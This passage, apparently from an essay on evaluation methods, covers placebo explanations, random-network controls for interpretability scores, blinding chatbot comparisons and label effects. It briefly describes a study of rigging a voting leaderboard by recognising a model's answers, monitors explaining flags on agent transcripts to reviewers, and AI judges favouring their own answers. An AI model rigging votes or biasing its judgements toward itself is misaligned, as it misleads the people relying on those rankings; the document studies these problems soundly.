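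Participants also answered the survey after seeing their errors and bonuses in the test. Those who had done well rated the practice section and the explanations' helpfulness higher. They may have judged the explanations by their own test results, like patients who guess their treatment from their recovery. Asking for the ratings before the test would have avoided this.

### A placebo taken from another case

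The placebos in the chess and pension studies were vaguer than the real explanations. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, avoided this by using real explanations from the wrong case. They studied a program that predicts a household's electricity consumption for the coming week. AI models turned the numbers behind each prediction into an explanation of up to 200 words, and the placebo was one written for a different week.

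The judges were two AI models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations, and no people took part. For each prediction, the judges estimated which of four ranges the error fell in and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the program's inputs, a number for each input's influence on the prediction, and the program's overall accuracy.

| What the judges received | Correct answers | Accuracy | Average confidence |
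|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54 of 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Real explanation | 115 of 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another week | 110 of 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content. The evidence for this is suggestive. The increase with real explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the increase with placebos was not quite (p = 0.051). Both increases were small on a five-point scale.

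The accuracy figures are weak evidence about whether the explanations were useful, because the judges could hardly do the task. The correct range was 5% to 15% for 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always chose that range would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the judges were in any of the three conditions. The differences in accuracy are also tiny. It would take roughly 9,000 independent answers per group to reliably detect a true gap of 2.1 percentage points between real explanations and placebos.

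These figures are unstable. In another experiment in the same paper, the judges had the same task and the same kinds of information, but real explanations appeared to slightly reduce their accuracy instead of slightly improving it. Accuracy was 0.417 without explanations and 0.392 with real ones.

The clearest effect on accuracy in the paper comes from an experiment without a placebo. The researchers gave the program unrealistic inputs and asked the judges whether its predictions were reliable. The judges recognised the unreliable predictions 30% of the time without an explanation and only 15% with one, which is a serious failure for anything meant to help with oversight. But without a placebo group, nobody can tell whether the content of the explanations reassured the judges or whether any fluent text would have done so.

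The researchers suggest that people may be even more susceptible to fluent text than AI judges are. This is plausible but needs testing with people. A person might skim the explanation and miss the mismatch, or immediately notice that it mentions the wrong week's consumption.

### A heat map that ignores the model

An explanation can also be a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that influenced an AI system's classification. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether six kinds of heat map help people learn to predict a classifier's answers, including its mistakes. They recruited 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed the screening. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to new images without seeing heat maps.

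Colin and colleagues gave one group a control map that highlighted the visually striking parts of each image, whether or not the classifier used them. They included it in case any heat map would make people pay more attention to the task.

The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of people who had no heat maps. The control group's ratio was 0.95 for a classifier of huskies and wolves, 1.02 for one that identified leaves, and 0.94 for one that often confused two kinds of fox. The researchers interpret the ratios below 1 as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

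The data don't fully support this. Performance fell in only two of the three tests, and the researchers don't report a significance test for the drop. Each group had about 30 people, who each made 21 predictions. For the huskies and wolves, the drop from 61.6% to 58.6% amounts to about 19 predictions out of 630, which could easily be chance. For the foxes, most of the drop came from the last of three rounds.

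A map that drew attention to the animal would probably still mislead people, because the husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. People would learn the wrong rule from it, so it would not be a neutral placebo.

The table shows test results for the three tasks people did, with electricity forecasting for comparison. For the huskies and wolves, the last column gives the best of the six methods.

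| Task | Participants | Measure | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | People | Score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pension age | People | Error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
| Husky or wolf | People | Correct predictions | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Electricity forecasts | Two AI models | Correct answers | 45.0% | 45.8% | 47.9% |

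In all three of the human tasks shown, people did slightly worse with placebo explanations than with no explanation. None of these differences is convincing on its own, but they affect how large the benefit of a real explanation appears. In the pension study, actionable explanations reduced the average error by 0.53 years compared with placebos, but by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation. Reporting only the comparison with placebos would make actionable explanations look about 50% more helpful.

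The results for foxes were more extreme. None of the six kinds of heat map made people more accurate than the group without heat maps, but three did better than the control map. An evaluator who compared the heat maps only with the control map could have concluded that these three were useful. A study therefore needs a group without explanations as well as a placebo group.

### Features from a shuffled network

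Researchers can make placebos for a language model's internal features by running the same extraction method on an untrained network. If the resulting features look as meaningful as those from a trained network, raters may be responding to patterns in the text rather than anything the trained network learned.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers in each of their small language model's weight matrices, the tables that determine what a network computes. This left the same numbers in a meaningless order. They then trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled network's activity.

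Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for these features.

Human raters scored features from the trained network as more interpretable, but in the automated test with Claude, features from the shuffled network had the higher median score. Single-token features explain much of the automated result, because they were more common in the shuffled network and their activity is trivial to predict. Among the remaining features, those from the trained network scored higher, and those from the shuffled network scored about as well as neurons with several unrelated meanings.

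A shuffled network can have a higher overall interpretability rate than a trained one if more of its features are single-token features, even when it does no better on those and worse on the rest. Suppose raters call 95% of single-token features interpretable in both networks, but only 60% of the trained network's other features and 10% of the shuffled network's. If single-token features make up 30% of the trained network's features and 80% of the shuffled network's, the overall rates are 70.5% and 78%. Evaluators should therefore report single-token features separately.

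The human result also depended on the scoring rubric, in which promoted tokens account for up to 3 of the 14 points. Shuffling destroys any sensible relation between a feature and these tokens, so even a perfectly clear feature from the shuffled network could get at most 11 points. It is fair to count the promoted tokens because they are evidence of what the network does with the feature, but scores based only on the texts would have shown whether raters could also tell the networks apart by what activates their features.

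The tokens a feature promotes are also a strong cue to which network it came from. A rater who sees that a feature responds to "file" and promotes random word fragments can infer that the network is a placebo, and may then judge the texts more harshly too. The human ratings would be more informative if the raters had also guessed which network each feature came from.

### Larger networks and stricter controls

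*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* extended the test in 2025 to a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers used untrained versions of the models and versions with randomly redrawn weights. For each autoencoder, an AI model explained 100 features, then used its explanations to judge whether marked words in other texts activated those features.

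Trained and random networks often had similar scores, especially among the larger models. A random network still responds to the word "small" in much the same way each time, which is enough for an autoencoder to find a "small" feature. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control, where the researchers removed this consistency by replacing each word's usual internal representation with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared.

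Written explanations can hide how simple the features of a random network are. The AI's explanation of one such feature began with "Adjectives describing size", but in the three published examples the feature was active only on the word "small". Someone who read the explanation without the examples would think that the network had a more general concept.

The researchers measured how wide a range of words each feature responded to. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, but in random networks they did not. Only trained networks had features that responded to many different words and were still easy to explain. The researchers conclude that a high average score is insufficient evidence that autoencoders have found something in trained networks, but not that autoencoders fail to find anything.

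The paper also states that automated scores in the 2023 study effectively distinguished trained networks from random ones. This conflicts with that study's appendix, where the random features had the higher median. The two studies agree more closely than the later one suggests, and in both, single-token features help the random networks score well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They used a trained language model and froze parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. In an automated test like the earlier ones, the version that came closest to an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.87, and the ordinary one scored 0.90.

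That version was only partly random. Its feature directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from where they started, and the part that determines when each feature is active trained normally. When the researchers froze that part instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The comparison suggests that an autoencoder can score high without learning its directions freely, but it doesn't show that random features are as interpretable as learned ones.

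Korznikov and colleagues also found abstract themes, such as kindness or future deadlines, in some of the best-scoring features from the frozen versions. They chose the examples and knew their source, so the test was not blinded. A useful next step would be to mix such features with ordinary ones and show them to raters who don't know which are which.

Besides using random controls to show what a method can score without learning, the same study measured how much each autoencoder misses. It generated artificial data from 3,200 known features and checked how many of them each autoencoder found. In the more realistic version, three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they could reproduce the data fairly well.

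*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activity on two sets of images. Measures that matched features with concepts people had labelled in the images gave the trained autoencoders clearly better scores. One common measure barely distinguished the three, and another gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

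Repeating a test on new text is another useful control. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scored single weights in language models, then rescored them on new texts. In models with most of their weights set to zero, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights was stable, compared with barely half in an ordinary pretrained model. A few percent of the ordinary models' weights passed one check on new texts, but almost none passed consistently when the researchers repeated it. Human ratings may have the same weakness if every rater sees the same few examples of a feature.

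### Choosing a placebo for an oversight tool

| Placebo | Match in length and format | Match in specificity | Could a participant expose it? | What comparing it with the real item isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank: the usual panel and pause, but no explanation | Layout and timing only | None | Immediately | The effect of the explanation itself, apart from the panel and the pause |
| Generic: a statement that would fit almost any case | Good, if the writer takes care | Poor | Often, after seeing several cases | The value of specific information |
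| Swapped case: a real explanation of another case | Exact on average | Exact on average | Yes, by comparing details with the case | Whether it matters that the explanation fits the case |
| Random model: the same method applied to an untrained network | Good, if the display is the same | Often poor, with many single-token features | Rarely from the texts, more easily from promoted tokens | What training added |

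Suppose a monitor flags an AI agent's transcripts and explains each flag to a human reviewer, who decides whether the agent did anything harmful. A blank placebo would show the flag and an empty panel for as long as the explanation normally takes to appear. This would have solved the problem in the chess study, where only the groups with explanations had to wait for the screen to clear. But reviewers would know they had no explanation, so their expectations could still affect the result.

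A generic placebo might be a statement that the transcript contains actions the monitor associates with harm. This is true but not useful, and a reviewer who reads it 20 times will notice that it never changes. Varying the wording helps only a little if every version is vague. A real explanation may also be more persuasive just because it mentions a file name and a step number, and comparing it with a generic placebo cannot rule this out.

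A swapped-case placebo does include such details. If every explanation appears once with its own transcript and once with another, the real and placebo sets contain exactly the same texts. Their average length, vocabulary and style are therefore the same, and nobody can tell the sets apart without looking at the transcripts.

The disadvantage is that the details are usually wrong. If the explanation mentions a file deleted at step 14 and the reviewer finds no deletion there, the placebo no longer passes as real, and the reviewer may distrust every later explanation, including accurate ones. Evaluators should ask reviewers to report mismatches, and should separately analyse the cases each reviewer saw before first reporting one.

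If few reviewers report a mismatch, most are accepting explanations without checking them and would probably also miss a real monitor's mistakes. Such a placebo can therefore test how carefully people use a tool as well as whether the tool helps.

Shymanski and colleagues regard random, misleading or false explanations as generally unsuitable for a baseline. Their objection is partly justified, because false details can make reviewers less accurate. Suppose reviewers are right about 70% of transcripts without explanations, 80% with real ones and 60% with swapped ones. Accuracy with real explanations is then 20 percentage points higher than with the swapped placebos, but only 10 points higher than with no explanation. The other 10 points come from the placebos misleading reviewers.

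Choosing a similar case makes the swap harder to detect but also makes the explanation more likely to be partly right. Even a random swap can be right by chance. In the electricity study, on average, about a third of the swapped explanations would have come from a week with the same correct answer. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing cases that look alike but have different correct answers, and by checking for accidental matches before the study starts.

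The same idea works for internal features. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers trained language models to have a quirk. A judge who knew the quirk scored how well the labels of active features revealed it. A judge who knows the quirk can easily see hints of it everywhere, so the researchers also had each judge score models from another family. They counted a score as evidence of the quirk only if it exceeded a threshold they calculated from these mismatched pairs.

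An evaluator can mix features from trained and random networks in one batch and ask people to rate each feature twice. Raters would first see only the texts that activate the feature, because meaningless promoted tokens could reveal that it came from a random network. They would then guess which kind of network it came from, see the tokens it promotes, and rate it again. If the trained network's features scored higher only in the second rating, their advantage would depend on the promoted tokens rather than the activating texts.

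## Comparing answers from anonymous chatbots

Anyone can take part in a blinded comparison of chatbots on Arena, a website formerly known as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, and two randomly chosen models answer it side by side with their names hidden. The visitor votes for the better answer and then sees the models' names. Arena combines the votes into a public ranking, which covered 157 models in early 2025.

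The models' names appear only after the vote, so they cannot affect it. They could affect later votes, though, because a frequent visitor sees hundreds of answers with the correct name attached and may gradually learn to recognise some models.

The easiest way to identify a model before voting is to ask it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that every model tested gave its own name or its maker's more than 90% of the time when asked "Who are you?" Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used such questions to trace 64 models that companies were testing privately on the site, and failed to trace another 14.

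### What a classifier can recognise

An answer's style can reveal which model wrote it, even when the answer contains no name. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots from 2024 had written an answer. After training on 10,000 answers from each chatbot, it identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then altered the answers in several ways, training a new classifier each time, to find out which cues mattered.

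| What the classifier received | Correct source |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased answers | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice was a strong cue. Shuffling the words, which destroys the grammar and the argument, lowered accuracy only to 88.9%. ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". Formatting was also a cue, because ChatGPT tended to use headings and bold text and many of Claude's answers had neither.

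Paraphrasing may still hide an answer's source from human raters, even though a classifier scored 91.4% on paraphrased answers. The classifier had been trained on paraphrased answers, whereas a rater who uses ChatGPT every day has learned its original style and may not recognise an answer once "certainly" has been removed. Raters could learn to notice the differences that remain after paraphrasing, but this is less of a problem if they have never seen the paraphrases before.

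Huang and colleagues used much simpler classifiers, which only had to decide whether an answer came from one particular model. On ordinary English prompts, a classifier that counted how often each word appeared in an answer was right 92% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the answer's length, which a person can see at a glance, was right 67% to 78% of the time.

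The 95% accuracy comes from a test in which half of the answers were from the target model. If all 157 models on Arena were equally common, only one answer in 157 would be. For every 1,000 answers, a classifier with 5% errors of each kind would correctly flag about 6 and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. A voter who thinks they recognise a model on Arena may be wrong just as often. In a study that compares only two methods, half the answers come from each, so the same skill would identify the right source 95% of the time.

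Newer AI models can identify a text's source without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single stories, news articles and opinion pieces, with no list of possible authors. It named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for 35.1% of those from eight other companies. It named the exact model for 10.7% of all the texts. Comparisons between two versions of one company's model may therefore be easier to blind than comparisons between rivals. However, Sun's classifier could tell four sizes of one model apart 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

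In explaining their answers, the AI detectors associated GPT models with hedged claims and curly quotation marks, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with clichés and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. An organiser can standardise the quotation marks and dashes without changing the wording, but removing the hedging or wit would mean rewriting the answer.

Some of the mistakes were consistent. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. A voter who made the same mistake and liked Claude would favour Kimi K3.

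Cues can also accumulate over many answers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models from one-word replies to requests such as "Name a smell". Five replies were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 28.1% of cases, and forty replies were enough in 92.5%. Identical formatting would not remove the cue, because the cue is the word itself. An organiser can make the replies harder to combine by assigning the models new letters for every question.

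### What a voter recognises

A classifier's high accuracy shows that answers contain cues to which model wrote them, but not how many voters notice those cues. Sun's classifier was trained on far more answers than a voter has read, and voters read answers for a different purpose. Huang's classifiers were also trained on dozens of answers to the same prompt from the model they were meant to identify, whereas a voter can ask something new.

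Arena doesn't ask voters to guess which models they are comparing, so even millions of votes cannot show how often voters recognise a model. Arena could measure this by asking a small random sample of voters to name both models, or answer "don't know", after they vote and before it reveals the names. Comparing new visitors with regular ones would show whether people learn to recognise models from the reveals. Some voters would probably guess that the better answer came from the more famous model, so a correct guess would not always mean that they had recognised it. Patients' guesses at the end of a drug trial are ambiguous in the same way.

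Recognition may also have little effect on ratings. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that participants' ability to tell therapists' answers from AI ones did not significantly predict their ratings. However, that study compared therapists with AI, not one chatbot with another, and people may feel more strongly about a chatbot they pay for.

A fairly small number of biased votes could change the rankings on Arena. Huang and colleagues simulated a cheat who could recognise a target model 95% of the time and always voted for it. Lifting the second-ranked model to first place took 696 such votes, about 3.5% of the votes it already had. The cheat would have needed about 45,000 prompts to cast them, because the target seldom came up. Arena told the researchers that it knew of no such attempts, and it has defences against them. But honest voters who recognise a favourite model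 and favour it when unsure would also raise its ranking, and defences against bots would not stop them.

### How style control works

Arena voters also tend to prefer a certain style, whichever model wrote the answer. Daynauth and Mars (2024) reported in *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences* that models with longer outputs tended to win blind comparisons of messages for a productivity app. Arena addresses this with style control, a statistical correction for the length of the answers and their use of headings, bold text and lists.

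The ordinary ranking gives each model a rating, Q, and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends on the gap between their ratings:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q_A − Q_B))

Models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model rated 1 point higher than its opponent wins 73% of the time. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes.

Style control adds four terms to the gap:

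Q_A − Q_B + b₁ × length + b₂ × headings + b₃ × bold + b₄ × lists

"Length" means how much longer A's answer is than B's, and the other three terms compare the answers in the same way. One way to measure the difference is to divide it by the total, so 600 words against 200 gives (600 − 200) / 800 = 0.5. The b values show how strongly voters respond to each element and are the same for all models. Fitting the formula gives both the b values and the ratings, but the new ranking uses only the ratings. It estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

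Suppose two models are equally good, but voters like long answers and b₁ is 1. Model A's answer has a length score of 0.5 in 80% of their contests and −0.5 in 20%. A wins 62% of the contests in which its answer is longer and 38% of those in which it is shorter, or 57% overall. The ordinary method would give A a lead of 0.30. Style control attributes the difference between the 62% and 38% win rates to length and gives the two models equal ratings.

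Now suppose voters don't care about length, but one in five recognises A from its phrasing and always votes for it. The rest are evenly split, so A wins 60% of the votes, a lead of 0.41. Style control does not remove this lead, because none of the four terms measures phrasing.

It would not fully correct for recognition through formatting either. The value for headings reflects how voters respond to headings in general, whichever model wrote them, so it cannot capture the response of a voter who takes a certain pattern of headings as a sign that the answer came from their favourite model.

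Style control can also overcorrect. If A's answers are longer because they mention risks that B leaves out, voters have a good reason to prefer them. The adjustment uses only the number of words, so it may attribute part of that advantage to length.

### A clinical study that hid the citations

An organiser can instead remove cues before anyone rates the answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 620 questions were based on ones that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. For each question, doctors in the relevant specialty compared two answers on five qualities, with the answers shown in random order and in an identical layout.

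The study randomly assigned about two thirds of the 149 physicians to see only the text of the answers and the rest to see citations as well. The researchers based their main analysis on the text-only group because the choice and style of citations could reveal which company's tool had written an answer.

The analyst was also blinded, working with disguised model names and following a plan fixed in advance. However, the study deliberately showed OpenEvidence more often than the other three models, so it received 742 ratings while the others received 508 to 539 each. Anyone who knew the design could have identified OpenEvidence from these counts, though the fixed plan left little room to use that knowledge.

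The main outcome was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a tool won minus the percentage it lost. These are the results for OpenEvidence:

| Quality | Text only | Text with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | 59.3 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 |
| Ease of verification | 26.2 | 59.7 |

Citations make an answer easier to check, so the large increase in the last row is unsurprising. The 21-point increase for completeness is harder to explain, because both groups of physicians judged the same kind of text. Some may have recognised OpenEvidence from its sources. Others may have rated everything else more generously because the sources impressed them, without knowing which tool they were reading. The study does not report asking physicians to guess which tool wrote each answer, which could have helped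 to separate these explanations.

Displaying the answers in the same format hid differences in font and page design, but not in the writing. In the published example, one answer explains its advice mostly in full sentences, while the other is mostly test names followed by dashes and brief notes. Length was also a cue, since GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons.

GPT-5.5's win difference for accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and 2.1 when it was longer. Either physicians were rewarding length or its shorter answers left out something important. The data do not show which, because answer length was not randomized, and style control would leave the same uncertainty.

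About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, so they were more likely to know its style. With both versions of the display combined, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 33.8 among account holders and 22.6 among the other physicians. Account holders may have recognised the tool, but they may also have signed up because they already liked answers of that kind. The result among the other physicians is more reassuring, because they preferred OpenEvidence despite having less chance to learn its style.

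People can prefer a familiar style without recognising its source. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models answer the same 620 questions and rank the answers, including their own, without names. On average, each model ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked them. Showing the names on a subset of the questions reduced this bias by 0.09 places. The models may have recognised their own writing or just preferred answers that resembled it. If physicians similarly prefer a style they read every day, hiding the chatbot's name will not remove that preference, and asking them to guess the source may not detect it.

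The company behind OpenEvidence also emailed the survey to physicians and paid those who took part. If the invitation named the company, the physicians could have guessed that its product was among the four. Blinding also doesn't control for the choice of questions. In the sensitivity analysis, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 14.1 on questions from HealthBench, a separate medical test.

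### Raters who had already seen the names

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) also describes its evaluation as blinded, but the raters had collected the answers themselves. Each of the 47 participants asked ten chatbots 62 questions each on the chatbots' own websites and saved the 620 answers. They later rated answers in a spreadsheet that left out the chatbots' names, comparing each answer with a reference answer written by experts.

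Raters could have recognized some chatbots' answers even after the names were removed from the spreadsheet. They had collected the answers themselves by pasting every question into a named chatbot, so they could have remembered a striking answer or learned the chatbots' styles. Most of them also used such tools at least 40 times a week. Perplexity, one of the ten chatbots, automatically searches the web, so any source numbers left in its answers would have identified it. The article does not mention asking raters to guess which chatbot wrote each answer.

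On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude averaged 3.1 and Gemini 3.0, while the other eight chatbots averaged 1.8 to 1.9. Even if participants had recognised every answer, their beliefs about the chatbots could explain this gap only by shifting the ratings by more than a full point, which is a large but possible effect.

Two details suggest that favouritism was not the main cause. Gemini averaged 3.9 on reasoning questions but only 1.7 on questions of professional knowledge, about the same as the eight weaker chatbots. A general liking for Gemini should have raised both scores. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on the same underlying model, also got almost identical ratings, although participants may have thought equally well of the two brands. Neither detail is much evidence about Claude, which scored fairly evenly across subjects.

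The organisers could have reduced the problem by having participants rate answers that someone else had collected. The participants might still have recognised a chatbot's style, but they could not have remembered seeing that exact answer under its name. In the clinical study, the organisers obtained the answers directly from the models, so the physicians never saw them with a name attached.

### The cost of removing citations and layout

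In the text-only version of the clinical study, physicians saw no reference list, so they had to judge the quality of an answer's sources only from what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. Agreement between physicians, after allowing for chance, was 9% for ease of verification and 23% to 38% for the other qualities. The 9% figure combines both versions of the display, but the missing citations may be one reason it was so low.

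Removing citations also changes what the study measures. A doctor who uses OpenEvidence can open the sources and check a dose before prescribing it, but the text-only comparison leaves out this benefit. The version with citations includes it, but raters may also score the tool higher because they recognise it. Layout involves a similar trade-off. A clear list can help a doctor find the dose quickly, and a model that organises its answers well would lose that advantage if every answer were converted to plain paragraphs.

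Feng and colleagues showed answers with and without citations to separate groups, which at least reveals how much the result depends on the citations. It would also help to compare the increase for OpenEvidence between physicians who had used it and those who had not. If the increase were just as large among those who had not, recognition would be a less likely explanation. However, only 49 physicians saw citations, so a larger study would give a clearer answer.

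Another option is to keep the citations but print them all in one format, with the same details in the same order. This hides a tool's citation style and lets raters check the sources, but they could still recognize a tool by the journals it tends to cite.

Raters could also score each answer before and after seeing its citations, as in the two-step rating suggested earlier for features from trained and random networks. They may be reluctant to change their first score much. Asking them both times to guess which chatbot wrote the answer would show whether the citations had revealed it.

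The same choice arises when a monitor flags an AI agent's transcript and cites the numbers of the steps that look suspicious. Those numbers may reveal which monitor wrote the explanation, but without them a reviewer would have to search the whole transcript to check the explanation.

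## Comparing AI writing with human writing

Many raters have an opinion about AI writing before they start reading. When they compare AI texts with human ones, suspecting that a machine wrote a text is enough to bias them, even if they can't tell which model it was.

### Who can tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles, label each one as human or AI, and explain each decision in a paragraph. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude and o1. The majority vote of five people who often used such models for their own writing was wrong about only one article, although they had no training or feedback. They beat most detection software, even when the researchers used paraphrasing and other tricks to disguise the AI's text.

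A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters. Five people who were each right 93% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would misclassify about one article in 300 by majority vote. Even one such person would be barely blind. If they were equally accurate on AI and human text, their Simple index would be 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86, higher than the 0.77 in the MDMA trial.

These annotators were looking for AI writing, whereas a rater checking a text for errors may never think about who wrote it. The study therefore measures how well experienced users can detect AI text, not how often they notice it during other tasks.

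The annotators relied heavily on words that AI models overuse, which an organiser can replace. They also noticed formality, originality and clarity, but raters often have to judge originality and clarity as part of the evaluation.

Readers without this experience may do much worse. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which readers could not distinguish AI poems from poems by acclaimed poets, and preferred the AI poems. Poems differ greatly from articles, though, so experience may not be the only reason for the contrast.

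*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) suggests that people can make their writing seem slightly more human if they have a reason to. Some writers in the study saw a warning about AI detection and others did not. Judges then read one text from each group and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text in 54% of 1,999 pairs. The study did not pair human texts with AI ones, so this figure does not measure how accurately judges can tell them apart.

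Experts may be the hardest raters to blind. Organisers recruit them because they know what good work in their field looks like, so they also notice when a text differs from what their colleagues would write. Many also use AI at work. In the clinical study described earlier, about half the physicians had accounts with one of the tools they were judging. People who rarely use chatbots are easier to blind but may be worse judges of a medical answer or a research proposal.

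### What a label does to a judgement

Haverals and Martin measured the label effect with *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. For each pair, participants chose the passage that better matched the intended style.

The 556 participants each judged five pairs under one of three conditions. Some saw the pairs labeled only A and B, and nothing on their screens mentioned AI. Others saw labels with the true sources, and the rest saw those labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

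| Labels | People chose the AI text | AI judges chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The texts were the same in every row, so the differences come from the labels. People slightly preferred the AI's versions when the texts had no labels, but that preference disappeared when the texts had true labels.

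The 13.7 points are the difference between being told that the AI text is human and being told that it is AI. A rater in a blinded study starts in between, with no information, so recognising the source should move their choice by only about half as much. If the effect grows in proportion to how often raters are right, the change in the AI's share of choices is roughly

change = −13.7 × (share of correct guesses − 0.5)

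Raters who correctly identified the AI's text 70% of the time would lower the AI's share by 2.7 points. At 93% accuracy, they would lower it by 5.9 points, more than the AI's 5.3-point lead over an even split. A panel of frequent chatbot users could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from the same unlabelled texts.

This probably overestimates the effect in most evaluations. The human label named Queneau and his translator, so some of the effect may come from the prestige of a published author, which wouldn't sway a rater who merely suspects that a person wrote something. Haverals and Martin also found a similar bias with plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested these only on AI judges.

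Without labels, the AI judges had no preference, but labels affected them 2.5 times as much as they affected people. Anyone who uses AI judges to check human ratings should hide the source from them too, and shouldn't assume they are neutral if they can infer it.

Another experiment, *Know Your Author* (2026), found no clear label effect. People rated short fiction that was labelled as human, labelled as AI or unlabelled. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Oddly, the unlabelled stories scored lowest, though ratings from readers with no information should fall between those of the other two groups.

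The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. The statistics in *Know Your Author* imply about 250 participants. If the three groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the human and AI labels runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 points. Haverals and Martin's effect, 0.28 on a standardised scale, would be about 0.4 points here, well inside that interval. The design may also matter, because a single label on a single story is easier to ignore than "human" and "AI" labels side by side, which prompt readers to choose between them.

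### Expert readers and detectable text

In label experiments, people are told the source, so these experiments can't show what happens when readers have to infer it from the writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) studied this indirectly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They had AI models and writers imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree for creative writers in the United States. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 other college-educated readers compared the excerpts without knowing their source.

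There were two kinds of AI excerpts. For the first, models received the same instructions as the writers. For the second, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on an author's complete works.

| How often readers chose the AI | Prompted AI: style | Prompted AI: quality | Fine-tuned AI: style | Fine-tuned AI: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
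| Other readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

(The paper gives the results for prompted AI mainly as odds ratios. The percentages above come from a conversion that reproduces its published percentages for fine-tuned AI.)

The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Among MFA-trained readers, the odds of choosing a prompted excerpt for its style were 6.3 times as high at the lowest detection score as at the highest. The experts may have rejected what they recognised as AI, but this result doesn't establish that.

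However, the detection score adds little evidence for this beyond the finding that experts preferred the human excerpts. It separated prompted AI from human writing almost perfectly, so a high score nearly always meant that an AI wrote the excerpt. Comparing the AI and human excerpts directly, without a detector, gives an odds ratio of 0.16, which is also a factor of about 6.3.

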